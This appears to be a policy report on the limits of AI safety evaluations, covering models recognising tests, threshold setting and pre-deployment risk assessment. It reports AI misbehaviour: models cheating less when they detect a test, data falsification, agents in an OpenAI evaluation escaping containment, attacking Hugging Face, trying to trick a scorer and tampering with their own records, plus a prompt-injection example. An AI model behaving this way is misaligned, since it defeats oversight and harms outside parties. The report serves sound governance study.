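| Claude Opus 5.5 | Recognition that shaped a choice | 36% |
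| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Recognition that shaped a choice | 43% |

The OpenAI and Claude figures are not comparable because the tests and definitions differ. The news site Transformer points out that Astra's true rate may be higher than 50.6% because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models.

The laboratory Neo Research found evaluation awareness in Chinese models too, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being evaluated to nearly the American level within a few months.

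### What recognition does to a clean result

If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, the trials it recognises are not evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so the evaluator should leave them out. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the model recognised 41.1% of those trials, only 1,767 remain, and the bound rises to about 0.17%.

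Evaluators can tell that the model recognised a test only if it mentioned the test or internal evidence revealed the recognition. If they could identify every such run, leaving those runs out would be a modest loss. But if the model recognised the test in all the other runs without leaving such signs, no usable trials remain, and the clean record sets no bound on how often the model would misbehave outside tests. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative, for instance if the most serious scenarios are the easiest to recognise.

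In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra so often recognised tests and the testing period was only three days.

Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered an opportunity to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single test environment. But if the result holds more widely, an evaluation that Fable 5.2 recognises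 as a test could understate its cheating about fivefold.

Evaluators cannot assume that models always behave better when they recognise a test, so they cannot treat every result as a lower bound on misbehaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' choices in safety tests with comparable choices in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it correctly what the evaluation was measuring shifted its performance substantially, and telling it something wrong shifted performance in the other direction.

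These results may be consistent. The line peralice added mentioned agent behaviour, which gave the model a good clue about the test's purpose. Models that misidentify a test's purpose may treat a safety test as a test of persistence and continue despite a warning. In either case, an evaluator needs to know the direction and size of the effect to correct a score. cheema's main criticism of Anthropic is that its safety document for Mythos 5.2 gives neither.

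The same uncertainty affects bad results. Astra often considered that the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise might be a simulation. If it attacked outside targets only when it had correctly concluded that they were fake, the 60 violations are much weaker evidence about real behaviour. But the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going out of bounds.

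Critics and OpenAI disagree about how much one of Astra's best results shows. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in very difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was easy to recognise as a test and that Astra reasoned about grading in at least half of the runs. OpenAI replies in part that this reasoning was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is different from noticing the trap. The distinction is fair, but it depends on the written reasoning being complete. OpenAI itself says the result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

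The most promising response is to make tests resemble ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method in which the new model writes the next reply in real conversations, with identifying details removed, and evaluators grade it. OpenAI tried this on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding tasks where either model had mentioned a test barely changed the comparison.

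Astra still mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic from several models. When a judge model had to pick the real run from a simulated and an original one, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, while random guessing would give 50%. Past conversations may also lack the rare situations that matter most. Outside evaluators usually don't have a company's private records, and older public conversations may not bring out the same failures, as OpenAI has acknowledged.

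### When the test itself is a hazard

The ExploitGym evaluation of July 2026 harmed an outside company. To learn what its models could do, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than it uses in public products. Agents that were stuck on their tasks escaped the isolated test environment and gained internet access. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They obtained limited private data and credentials for some of its systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

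Poor test design contributed to the attack. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from the 198 that no model had ever solved. The agents rarely gave up, and some turned to riskier methods as they spent more effort on a task. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, and that stealing answers was secondary. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

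OpenAI had missed earlier signs. One of its teams noticed agents communicating without permission in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI fixed the immediate security problems and resumed testing without understanding the wider significance. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, but OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alarm until 19 July. OpenAI disclosed its involvement two days later and has called the incident a "warning shot".

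METR's account is fairly strong evidence about the agents' motives because its investigators, together with one from Redwood Research, read or analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. But OpenAI could redact non-public information, and there was so much material that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigation also covered mainly 7 to 13 July and left out the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agents under investigation had also tried to tamper with their own records, and more than 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes the false entries the investigators saw as easy to notice.

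The incident shows that eliciting a model's full ability conflicts with testing it safely. Evaluators get closer to that ability by removing safeguards, setting very hard tasks and allowing plenty of computing time, but each of these also makes an escape more likely or more damaging. A government that requires such tests would therefore need to set conditions for how developers and outside evaluators contain the models.

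OpenAI has since introduced stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will be enough. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that Anthropic has reported similar escapes and that METR itself has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty created by such disclosures.

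### Which limits have a remedy

Money and better practice can reduce most of the measurement problems. Evaluators can try harder to elicit abilities, score each run under several rules, replace questions that are no longer useful and remove broken tasks. None of this needs a scientific breakthrough, but it can be expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to investigate one incident. Developers could fix much of the access problem by giving evaluators more time and information. Better isolation and monitoring would also make dangerous tests safer, though an escape would still be possible.

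No matter how hard evaluators try to elicit a model's abilities, its failure on a test will not set a firm upper limit on what it can do. Larger human trials would narrow the gap between test scores and actual harm, but the gap will remain for the worst outcomes, such as epidemics, because researchers cannot ethically cause one to check whether a test predicted it.

Evaluation awareness is the hardest limit for a regulator who wants to rely on clean results. More realistic tests reduce the number of runs in which models' outputs mention being tested, and experiments like those of Hsu and Arnesen can estimate how much models' beliefs about whether they are being tested affect their behaviour. But when a model's output doesn't mention a test, evaluators cannot reliably confirm that the model was unaware of it, and the written reasoning they mostly rely on is becoming less informative.

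## The case that evaluations are too vague to govern by

Even if evaluators could measure a model's abilities perfectly, someone would still have to decide which abilities to measure and what the results mean for its release. Critics from several camps object that laws built on evaluations leave these decisions to the developers. Put together, their objections form an argument with four steps:

1. Under a law that only requires developers to evaluate their models, developers make the choices that determine the result.
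2. A score does not express a risk, so even a good test cannot settle whether a release is safe enough.
3. A developer can therefore comply without showing that the release is safe.
4. The burden of proof then falls on the public, because the release goes ahead unless someone else shows that it is dangerous.

### What a duty to evaluate leaves open

Suppose a law requires only that developers evaluate, before release, whether a model could help with cyberattacks. A developer would still have at least five things to decide:

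| Open question | A lenient answer | A strict answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which threats? | Attacks by lone amateurs | Attacks by amateurs, criminal groups and states |
| Which tasks? | Multiple-choice questions about security | Breaking into a simulated company network |
| How much elicitation? | One attempt, with safeguards on | Many attempts, with good tools and safeguards off |
| What counts as failing? | Outperforming every human expert | Giving a novice noticeable help |
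| What happens after a fail? | A note in the safety document | No release until new safeguards pass a test |

Two developers could both evaluate the same model, one making only lenient testing choices and the other only strict ones, and easily reach opposite conclusions. The choice of elicitation alone can reverse the conclusion. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of a model's ability to do AI research. It later recalculated the score to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72.

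The EU has faced this problem since August 2025, when its AI Act began requiring providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate possible systemic risks. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues had warned in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) that no standards existed for the quality of such evaluations. In February 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* still called it a challenge to get meaningful information from evaluations without imposing an excessive burden. Nine of its authors work at the EU AI Office, according to the European Commission, so this is partly the regulator's own view.

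An EU code of practice supplies some of the missing detail. It calls for a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in a model and safeguards that attackers get round. But Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave the margin out. Some developers also treat a capability threshold as the point at which they must not release a model, while others treat it as the point at which they must add particular safeguards.

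Some of the clearest evidence about vague legal duties comes from American government agencies. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) examine the 2018 Evidence Act, which requires agencies to plan evaluations of their "significant" programmes but lets them decide which programmes count. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security listed 26 AI applications that affect people's rights, including facial recognition and traveller screening, but its evaluation plan for 2025 did not mention AI. The Department of Labor planned 26 evaluation projects for 2023 and 2024 but only two for 2026.

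These agencies use AI but don't develop frontier models, and some of their neglect comes from a shortage of staff and money. Still, they show that an organisation can fulfil a duty to evaluate while ignoring the systems that most need evaluation. The first step of the argument therefore holds for any law that imposes only a general duty to evaluate. It is weaker against a law with detailed rules, if someone enforces them.

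### Whether developers' reports support their conclusions

If developers make all the important choices, they may report plenty of results without explaining why those results mean that a model is safe. Several reports from spring 2025 had this problem.

OpenAI described four biology tests of its o3 model. It considered one test nearly saturated because the model did so well, and on the other three the model matched or substantially outperformed human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It did not explain what result would have led to a different conclusion. OpenAI also judged that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not specify what percentage would be sufficient.

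Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge relevant to weapons, but gave no human scores for comparison. It concluded that the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the most difficult stages of making a weapon. A reader could not tell whether Google DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert, or stronger but still safe. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its decision was based on.

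The conclusions may still have been right. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no significant benefit for novices on the core tasks, fits OpenAI's conclusion fairly well. Anthropic responded to its own result by requiring stronger safeguards for Opus 4. But outsiders could not check the reasoning, because the published scores did not show how the developers had reached their conclusions. These reports also predate the EU's duty to evaluate, so they mainly show what developers publish when nobody prescribes the content. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues still described public reporting of safety evaluations as lacking in detail and comprehensiveness.

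People who work on evaluations had raised similar concerns earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts from AI developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. Thirteen of them agreed that evaluations can indicate that a model is unsafe but cannot prove that it is safe. Eight linked the difficulty of acting on results to a lack of standards, six mentioned that safety thresholds are hard to set, and two called evaluations "pointless" without enforcement.

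One interviewee observed that many companies run evaluations without deciding in advance what result would be acceptable, which leaves executives to judge the results afterwards. Another claimed that some companies avoid evaluations so that nobody can hold them responsible for flaws they knew about. The sample is small and the interviews are almost three years old. But agreement among 13 of 16 people is notable because many of them make their living from evaluations, and nothing in the later evidence contradicts their main point.

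The Ada Lovelace Institute also found that worrying evaluation results rarely delayed a release by much. The main exception its interviewees gave was GPT-4, which OpenAI held back for red-teaming and to add safeguards. By contrast, the US Federal Trade Commission made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete a racially biased facial recognition system and the data behind it, and banned the company from using the technology for five years. The Commission could do this because it had legal powers over the company that evaluators lack.

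### Whether a threshold can stand in for a risk

An evaluation score leaves out attackers, access, defences and damage, as the ransomware estimate showed. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues more broadly that even well-executed model evaluations are not enough to prevent harm, and that assessors need to examine the organisations and social settings in which people use AI.

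Defenders of thresholds can reply that a score does not have to express a risk if the threshold already reflects one. A regulator would decide how much harm is tolerable, work out what level of ability would cause that much, and put the threshold there. In the ransomware example, a 6.4% success rate gave expected damage of about $102 million a year. Suppose the government would tolerate another $50 million:

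2,000 attempts × success rate × $0.8 million per success = $152 million

success rate ≈ 9.5%

Experts would then estimate which benchmark score corresponds to a 9.5% success rate, and that score would become the threshold. Developers could apply the rule without estimating any damage themselves.

The threshold would be valid only while the other factors stayed the same. If AI also let criminals make twice as many attempts, a success rate of 9.5% would mean damage of about $305 million, and a model just under the threshold would cause far more harm than the government had agreed to. Someone would have to keep the risk assessment up to date and adjust the threshold to match. Three interviewees in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study doubted that current tests allow this kind of translation. One said that even with an agreed level of acceptable risk, "I'm not sure how we would do it."

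So the second step is correct about scores, but it does not rule out a law that uses them. It means that a capability threshold set without a risk assessment is arbitrary, and a developer that stays below such a threshold has not shown that its model is safe. This establishes the third step for most of the thresholds developers have set for themselves.

### Making developers defend their assumptions

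One remedy is to keep the evaluations but require developers to explain why anyone should believe them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that developers publish and justify each assumption behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the justifications. Developers could withhold details that would help attackers.

Three of these assumptions concern models that already exist:

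- **The evaluators have thought of every relevant threat.** For misuse, they need to find every route that attackers could find, which is hard if the attackers work for a state. For a model that acts on its own, they would also need to find routes that the model might notice and people would not.
- **The proxy tasks are valid.** A failed proxy is reassuring only if no model could do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. Suppose a model fails to write new malicious software. It might still manage an attack with software that criminals already sell.
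- **The elicitation was adequate.** Evaluators might be able to justify this for misuse, where they only have to outdo the attackers. Barnett and Thiergart do not know how anyone could justify it for a model that acts on its own.

Forecasts about future models rest on seven further assumptions. For example, evaluators must track everything that makes models more capable, including better data, better algorithms and more computing power. They also need a record of accurate forecasts, which did not exist in 2024.

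Under the proposal, development would stop if evaluations show that a model is too likely to be dangerous, or if the developer's justifications are missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability", which is a demanding standard because they must all hold at once. If a reviewer gives each of the three assumptions about existing models an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73%. To be 95% confident in all three together, the reviewer would need to be about 98% confident in each. A false assumption would make a clean test result much weaker evidence of safety, though it would not make the model itself dangerous.

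The proposal directly addresses the third step of the argument. A developer could no longer comply just by running tests, and a regulator would have a reason to refuse even if the tests had found nothing. Barnett and Thiergart still want evaluations to be run even when the developers cannot justify the assumptions behind them, because the results are informative. They object only to using those results as proof of safety.

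The rule could be either extremely strict or nearly as vague as the one it replaces. Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions for models that might act on their own. A regulator that applied the rule strictly would therefore have to halt the development of any model with a serious risk of doing so. They accept this consequence, but many governments would not. To avoid a halt, a regulator could accept weaker justifications, but "adequate" would then mean whatever the regulator was prepared to approve. Ziosi and colleagues have a related worry about safety cases, the structured arguments that some developers now use to justify a release. Because safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, they may create a false sense of safety.

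### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", a more basic charge than leaving assumptions unstated. They mean that developers keep the terms of safety engineering but change the requirements attached to them. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, and write mainly about military and other safety-critical uses of AI.

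Khlaaf and Myers West's main example is the safety case. Engineers in other industries use the term for an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. The limit on risk comes first, and the safety case has to show that the system stays within it. Google DeepMind reversed this order by proposing to use a safety case to set a target for how robust its safeguards should be. Anthropic proposed "affirmative cases" that a model would not cause a large-scale catastrophe, but gave no numerical limit and did not define a catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West make a similar complaint about red-teaming, which in computer security means staging an attack to find out whether an organisation can detect and respond to it.

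The older standards contain the numbers missing here. The strictest of four widely used safety levels allows a protective system to fail between 0.001% and 0.01% of the times it is needed. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30,000 independent trials without a failure to support the looser figure, and 300,000 to support the stricter one. In Gray Swan's November contest, 0.3% of attacks on the most resistant model succeeded. If each attack counts as a time the safeguards were needed, that rate belongs two levels below the strictest. The comparison is rough because attackers learn from their failures, unlike the faults engineers usually design for. But it shows that developers could state their safety claims in a form that a test can refute.

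Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that "general" safety is impossible to test. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. On this view, a score on a set of puzzles cannot establish that a model is fit to select military targets or run a power station. The argument is convincing when someone has chosen a use, but it is less helpful when a model is sold to everyone, because the buyer who causes harm may have a purpose that no regulator has listed. Testing for dangerous abilities is a reasonable response to that problem, even if it falls short of aircraft certification.

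The paper is also partly out of date, because it treats many of the abilities that developers test for as speculative, and models have since broken into a well-secured simulated network and attacked a real company. But its central complaint does not depend on how capable the models are. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much harm other people must accept, and at present this is usually the company that wants to release the model. In American aviation, by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Khlaaf and Myers West, following the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, think that technologists should estimate risks and democratic institutions should decide which ones to accept. They admit that agreeing on such limits can take years or decades, which is a serious drawback when developers release new models every few months.

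### Where the burden of proof falls

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence go further and consider evaluations harmful. They start from leading AI researchers' 2023 warning about the risk of human extinction. They argue that when experts disagree about whether a research programme could kill everyone, the companies should have to prove that it won't before they continue. In their view, evaluation regimes instead let companies carry on until an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous.

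The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. The table compares two possible default rules:

| What the tests find | Release allowed unless someone shows danger | Release forbidden unless the developer shows safety |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability | The developer must add safeguards or hold back | No release unless the developer shows that safeguards are sufficient |
| Nothing, after careful testing | Release | Release only if the rest of the developer's case is convincing |
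| Nothing, after poor testing | Release | No release |

The tests are the same under both rules, so evaluations do not themselves put the burden on the public. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, people may generally do whatever no law forbids, so the public carried the burden before anyone had evaluated a model. Testing can also go with the opposite rule, as it does in American procurement law. According to Ho and colleagues, companies that sell to the federal government must keep evidence that their products meet the contract's quality requirements and provide it to the agency as required.

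The fourth step is therefore wrong about evaluations in general, but right about any law that allows release whenever the tests find nothing, as most company thresholds do. If evaluations cannot prove that a model is safe, "nothing found" is the best result a developer can get, and whether the model can then be released depends on the default rule. The default also affects how hard a developer looks for problems, because if finding nothing is enough for release, a weak test serves the developer better than a strong one.

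The campaigners also complain that evaluations have absorbed money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for binding laws. Defenders reply that legislators find it easier to require tests that already exist, from organisations that already know how to run them. Without these, a legislature would have to create an authority with broad powers and let it work out the details later, which takes more political will. Some defenders also credit evaluators with helping to pass the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

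Neither side can prove its case, because nobody knows what legislators would have done without evaluators. But governments have come to rely on them. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, describes agreements under which an American government centre tests models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that policymakers are increasingly turning to evaluators who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that build them.

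The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than people. The defenders' argument also gives legislators no reason to wait for good tests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) treats a lack of evidence as a reason to act, and recommends laws that produce more evidence.

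### Whether more detailed rules would solve the problem

The obvious reply to a complaint about vagueness is to write more precise rules, and Ho and colleagues think that much of the legal basis for them already exists in the United States, at least for AI that the government uses itself. They describe a law school that nearly licensed an AI product under terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it. A federal agency could not properly have accepted those terms for a high-stakes system, because White House guidance requires agencies to test such systems in realistic conditions before use, write an impact assessment, have someone independent within the agency review it, and continue monitoring afterwards.

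One paper calls for evaluation to continue throughout a system's use and to measure its effects on people. Of the seven methods it compares, including benchmarks, red-teaming and audits, only pilot tests with randomised trials can show that a system caused a change in outcomes. One such trial in Colorado tested a generative AI tool that helped staff establish the facts in benefit claims. The staff liked the tool, but the trial did not find that it saved time. An agency that had relied on user feedback would probably have bought the tool for a time saving that the trial did not find.

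But precise measures do not help much if the organisation being assessed chooses them. US Customs and Border Protection uses a system that flags travellers and cargo as potential threats. Its published measures included how often the system was running and the value of the drugs it had helped to seize, and the agency beat its target on every one. None of the measures covered the system's accuracy or how often it flagged innocent people. The Social Security Administration aimed to process disability claims in an average of 164 days in 2023 and took 218. It then set its target for 2025 at 215. All of these targets were specific, and an AI developer that sets its own thresholds could likewise choose ones that are easy to meet.

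A regulator could settle four of the five open questions itself by naming the threats, requiring certain kinds of task, setting a minimum for elicitation and deciding the consequences of failing. The passing score is harder to set, because it depends on how much harm is acceptable and on a risk assessment that connects the harm to the score. Randomised trials can supply some of the evidence for everyday uses such as benefit claims, but not for rare catastrophes.

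Detailed rules also make it easier for developers to train for the test. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that regulators keep some of their tests secret, which would require regulators to employ people who can write good ones. In 2024 it ranked gathering evidence for policy as the most workable regulatory use of evaluations at the time, followed by investigating a particular model or company, and then deciding whether a model may go on sale. It still recommended that regulators have the power to block releases that appear unsafe, which they could use without waiting for a model to fail a prescribed test.

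## How a risk assessment is done before deployment

If no test has ruled out a release, a regulator needs reason to think it would do too much harm before blocking it. A risk assessment can provide that reason. The assessor works through the five stages of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and repeats the analysis whenever the developer adds safeguards.

### Fixing the scope

The harm a model causes depends on who can use it and how, so the assessor starts by describing its users and uses. Ziosi and colleagues include in this description the intended uses, likely users, operating conditions and boundaries of the system, as well as unintended uses such as foreseeable misuse. A frontier model is hard to describe this way because its abilities depend on prompts and on the tools that other companies connect to it. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could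 misuse their systems.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a scope for a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Anyone with a free account can use the model, and an AI assistant monitors activity and reports suspected violations to staff. Both the free access and the monitoring affect the risk estimate. If the developer published the model's parameters instead, nobody would monitor its use, and the assessor would have to start again.

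This is also the time to set the limit on acceptable harm, before anyone knows the result. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends doing most of the work before the final training run. Developers can predict roughly what a larger model will be able to do from the performance of smaller ones, so they can work out in advance which safeguards they will need. After that, they mainly have to test the finished model and look for surprises. The paper also recommends starting early because strong security takes a long time to build and a company close to a release date is under commercial pressure to compromise on safety.

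### Finding the hazards

Campos and colleagues propose that developers start with published lists of AI risks and remove a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or does not apply to the model. Red-teamers then search for hazards that are not on any list. For example, if a model can read very long prompts, a user can supply dangerous knowledge that the model did not learn in training.

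*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic search. It sorts the features of an AI system and its surroundings into four groups: what the system can do, what it knows about dangerous subjects, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor takes one feature at a time, assumes it is as strong as it plausibly could be, holds everything else fixed and considers what harm becomes possible. The assessor then considers combinations of features. Good reasoning, knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network may each be fairly harmless, but a system with all three could plan a sophisticated attack.

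Wisakanto and colleagues also have assessors consider both how a system might competently carry out a harmful plan and how it might do a useful task badly. Ordinary accuracy tests detect mistakes more easily than they detect harmful competence, which Wisakanto and colleagues expect to do more damage.

Murray and colleagues took a narrower, more detailed approach to hacking. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, combining standard lists of attackers, targets and methods gives 560 possible scenarios. The team dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems, and modelled nine.

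Wisakanto and colleagues defend their broader approach by saying that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They have a point, because careful arithmetic can't correct for a hazard that the assessor overlooked. But a regulator who has to check an estimate against a limit in dollars or deaths also needs detailed models of at least the largest hazards.

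### Tracing the path from hazard to harm

Engineers have standard techniques for working out how a hazard could lead to harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how to apply several of them to AI. Suppose, for example, that criminals attack a certain type of firm 1,000 times a year, and 1% of the attacks succeed.

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes, which it joins with AND and OR. In the example, an attack succeeds only if the criminals get into the network AND avoid detection (a 25% chance) AND encrypt the files beyond recovery (80%). They can get in by tricking an employee (3%) OR by exploiting a software flaw (2%). If these two ways in are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

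1 − (0.97 × 0.98) ≈ 5%

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is then:

5% × 25% × 80% = 1%

The tree also shows where defences would do the most good. Criminals have to avoid detection whichever way they get in, so halving their chance of avoiding it would halve the number of successful attacks. If employees were trained to recognise fraudulent emails, criminals could still get in through the software flaw.

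An event tree goes in the other direction, starting with an event, such as a criminal asking an AI model for help, and branching according to whether each safeguard works. The assessor gives every branch a probability and adds up the probabilities of the paths that end in harm. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The branches depend on whether criminals adapt it, whether existing defences detect the new method and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread power cuts.

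In failure mode and effects analysis, an assessor goes through a system part by part and lists how each part could fail, why, and with what effect. Touzet and colleagues apply this to the training that should make a model behave well. If the training rewards answers that trick human reviewers, the model may learn to deceive people and later take harmful actions that nobody requested. An extended version of the analysis ranks failures by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they are. Deception would rank high even if it were rare, because it could be catastrophic and is very hard to notice.

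These techniques suit machines made of parts that engineers designed and can test separately. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network does not divide into such parts, and that an AI system may find a route to harm that no one has diagrammed. They therefore trace paths forwards from the system's features and backwards from possible harms, and require assessors to record the assumptions behind each step.

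One example is an AI assistant that draws on a store of documents. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, and the assistant adds it to the store. Later the assistant retrieves it while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. A test of the model without the document store would miss this attack.

Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which technique suits which AI risk, so two teams could model the same threat in ways that are hard to compare.

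### Estimating likelihood and severity

The next step is to estimate the probabilities and damage along the path. Murray and colleagues first estimate the damage without AI, using crime data, past cases and expert reviewers. To check that reviewers were paying attention, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three, which is encouraging, but this was a test of only one person.

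As in the ransomware estimate, experts then judge what attackers could do with a model of a given ability. They do this for each step of an attack, using about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty to represent different levels of ability. Their answers form a curve that gives a probability for a new model once its score is known. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had earlier demonstrated the idea with scores from Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles.

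Each expert gives a best guess for every factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again. A computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. From the resulting range of possible damage, the assessor can state the chance that the damage will exceed a given amount.

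The work is slow. Each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates for the model of ransomware attacks on small firms, and one such model can take up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the experts for all nine scenarios. The AI of 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of them, most in phishing by amateurs, where it could write personalised emails and gather information about the victims.

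The expected damage fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Part of the fall is probably an artefact, because their ranges were also narrower than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages. No single factor explained the increase across the scenarios. AI affected the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage, so an evaluation that covers only the success rate could miss much of the added risk.

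Wisakanto and colleagues avoid exact probabilities because they consider them falsely precise for events that have never happened. Their assessors choose from broad bands of likelihood and from six levels of severity, which run from marginal to globally catastrophic. To estimate the likelihood, an assessor can break it into three parts:

chance of harm = chance that the capability exists × chance that someone misuses it × chance that the misuse causes harm

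If team members disagree, they review each other's reasoning and choose the highest reasonable estimate. A spreadsheet then combines the results into a report card. The spreadsheet was still an early version in initial user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it. The bands are good enough for ranking risks, but some span a factor of ten or more, so they often cannot show whether a system is just above or just below a limit.

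### A worked example

Suppose each successful attack in the invented example costs the victim $2 million. Without AI, the expected damage is:

1,000 attacks × 1% × $2 million = $20 million a year

A developer now wants to release a new model that does well in evaluations of breaking into networks. Experts conclude that criminals using it would get in 15% of the time instead of 5%. If the other steps stay the same, the overall success rate rises to 3% (15% × 25% × 80%). If every attacker used the model and it had no safeguards, the expected damage would be $60 million.

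But the developer has a safeguard. Red-teamers estimate that it denies the model's help in 80% of attacks, and those attackers carry on without it and succeed 1% of the time, as before. The event tree has two branches that matter:

| Branch | Attacks | Success rate | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard denies help | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| Model helps | 200 | 3% | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1.4% | 14 |

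Fourteen successful attacks cost $28 million, which is $8 million more than without the model. If the regulator's limit is $10 million of added damage a year, the system passes.

The 3% and the 80% came from the evaluations, the number of attacks and the cost of each success from crime data, and the limit from the regulator. A change in any of these numbers could reverse the decision.

Suppose another team evaluates the same model with better tools and finds that it can also help criminals avoid detection. Experts then raise their estimate of the assisted success rate to 10%, so the 200 assisted attacks lead to 20 successes instead of 6. Total successes rise to 28, and the expected damage rises to $56 million. The added risk is now $36 million, so the system fails by a wide margin even though the model hasn't changed. This could realistically happen, since better scaffolding raised GPT-4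 Turbo's score on CyberSecEval 2 from 5% to 71%.

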